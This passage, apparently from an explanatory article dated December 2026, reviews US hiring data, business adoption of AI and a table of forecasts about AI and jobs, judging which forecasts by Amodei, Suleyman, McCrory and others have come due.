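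Hiring is weak, however. Employers added an average of 67,000 jobs a month over the year before November, then cut 6,000 that month. The Straits Times describes young Americans as virtually locked out of the labour market, and lists uncertainty about AI among several reasons companies are leaving vacancies unfilled. Finance, one of the industries Amodei named, has lost 129,000 jobs since May 2025, according to REBusinessOnline's *U.S. Employment Falls Well Short of Forecasts, 6,000 Jobs Lost in November*. That is between 1 and 2 per cent of its workforce. Professional and business services, which include law and accounting, gained 17,000 jobs in November, according to IndustryWeek's *November Jobs Report* (2026).

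Companies are still using AI far less than they could. A Census Bureau survey found that a quarter of American businesses used it in late 2026, though more than 60 per cent did in computing and publishing. In a third-quarter Gallup survey, 53 per cent of employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent said they used it every day. McKinsey found in August that AI had some effect on operating profit at 37 per cent of companies, a share that had not grown.

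Much of this use helps people do their jobs instead of replacing them. In a sample of conversations with Claude, 52 per cent involved assistance and 45 per cent automation, according to Anthropic figures from January 2026 reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Own AI Safety Researcher Warns Almost All Humans Will Become 'Permanently Unemployable'*. The sample could understate automation if companies run their most automated work through other software. McCrory also found no occupation in which people used Claude for every task.

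### Which claims have come due

| Claim | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg: AI works as a mid-level engineer | End of 2025 | Broadly right about writing code, but the standard is vague |
| Axios: companies suddenly start replacing staff | "Perhaps" 2026 | Failed |
| Amodei: unemployment of 10–20% | May 2026 to May 2030 | Wrong for the earliest date, not yet due for the latest |
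| Amodei: half of entry-level office jobs disappear | May 2026 to May 2030 | Not yet due; hiring is weaker, but losses are far below half |
| McCrory: AI does not noticeably raise unemployment | July 2027 | On course |
| Suleyman: AI fully automates most office tasks | February to August 2027 | Not yet due, and behind schedule |
| Farley: half of white-collar jobs disappear | June 2035 | Not yet due |
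| Senate staff: AI and automation replace 97 million jobs | October 2035 | Not yet due |

Axios described its forecast for 2026 as the "common consensus" in business, and the employment figures clearly contradict it. Amodei's range is much harder to disprove, because it covers four years and he said only that AI "could" have these effects. A calm labour market in 2026 is also weak evidence about 2030. In the model by Korinek and colleagues, nearly all of the difference between the modest and extreme scenarios appears after 2027.

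Suleyman's forecast will be the first major one to be tested. If he meant only that AI would be able to do most office tasks, he may be nearly right, since in studies language models already produce usable answers to most text-based tasks. But he said the tasks would be fully automated, and in October 2026 OpenAI's agents still failed at most research tasks that take people more than a few hours. Companies would also have to hand the work over to AI within nine months, and most employees still do not use AI every day.

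McCrory's forecast ends a month before Suleyman's. Both could be right only if companies automated most office work and the staff either kept their jobs or found others almost immediately.
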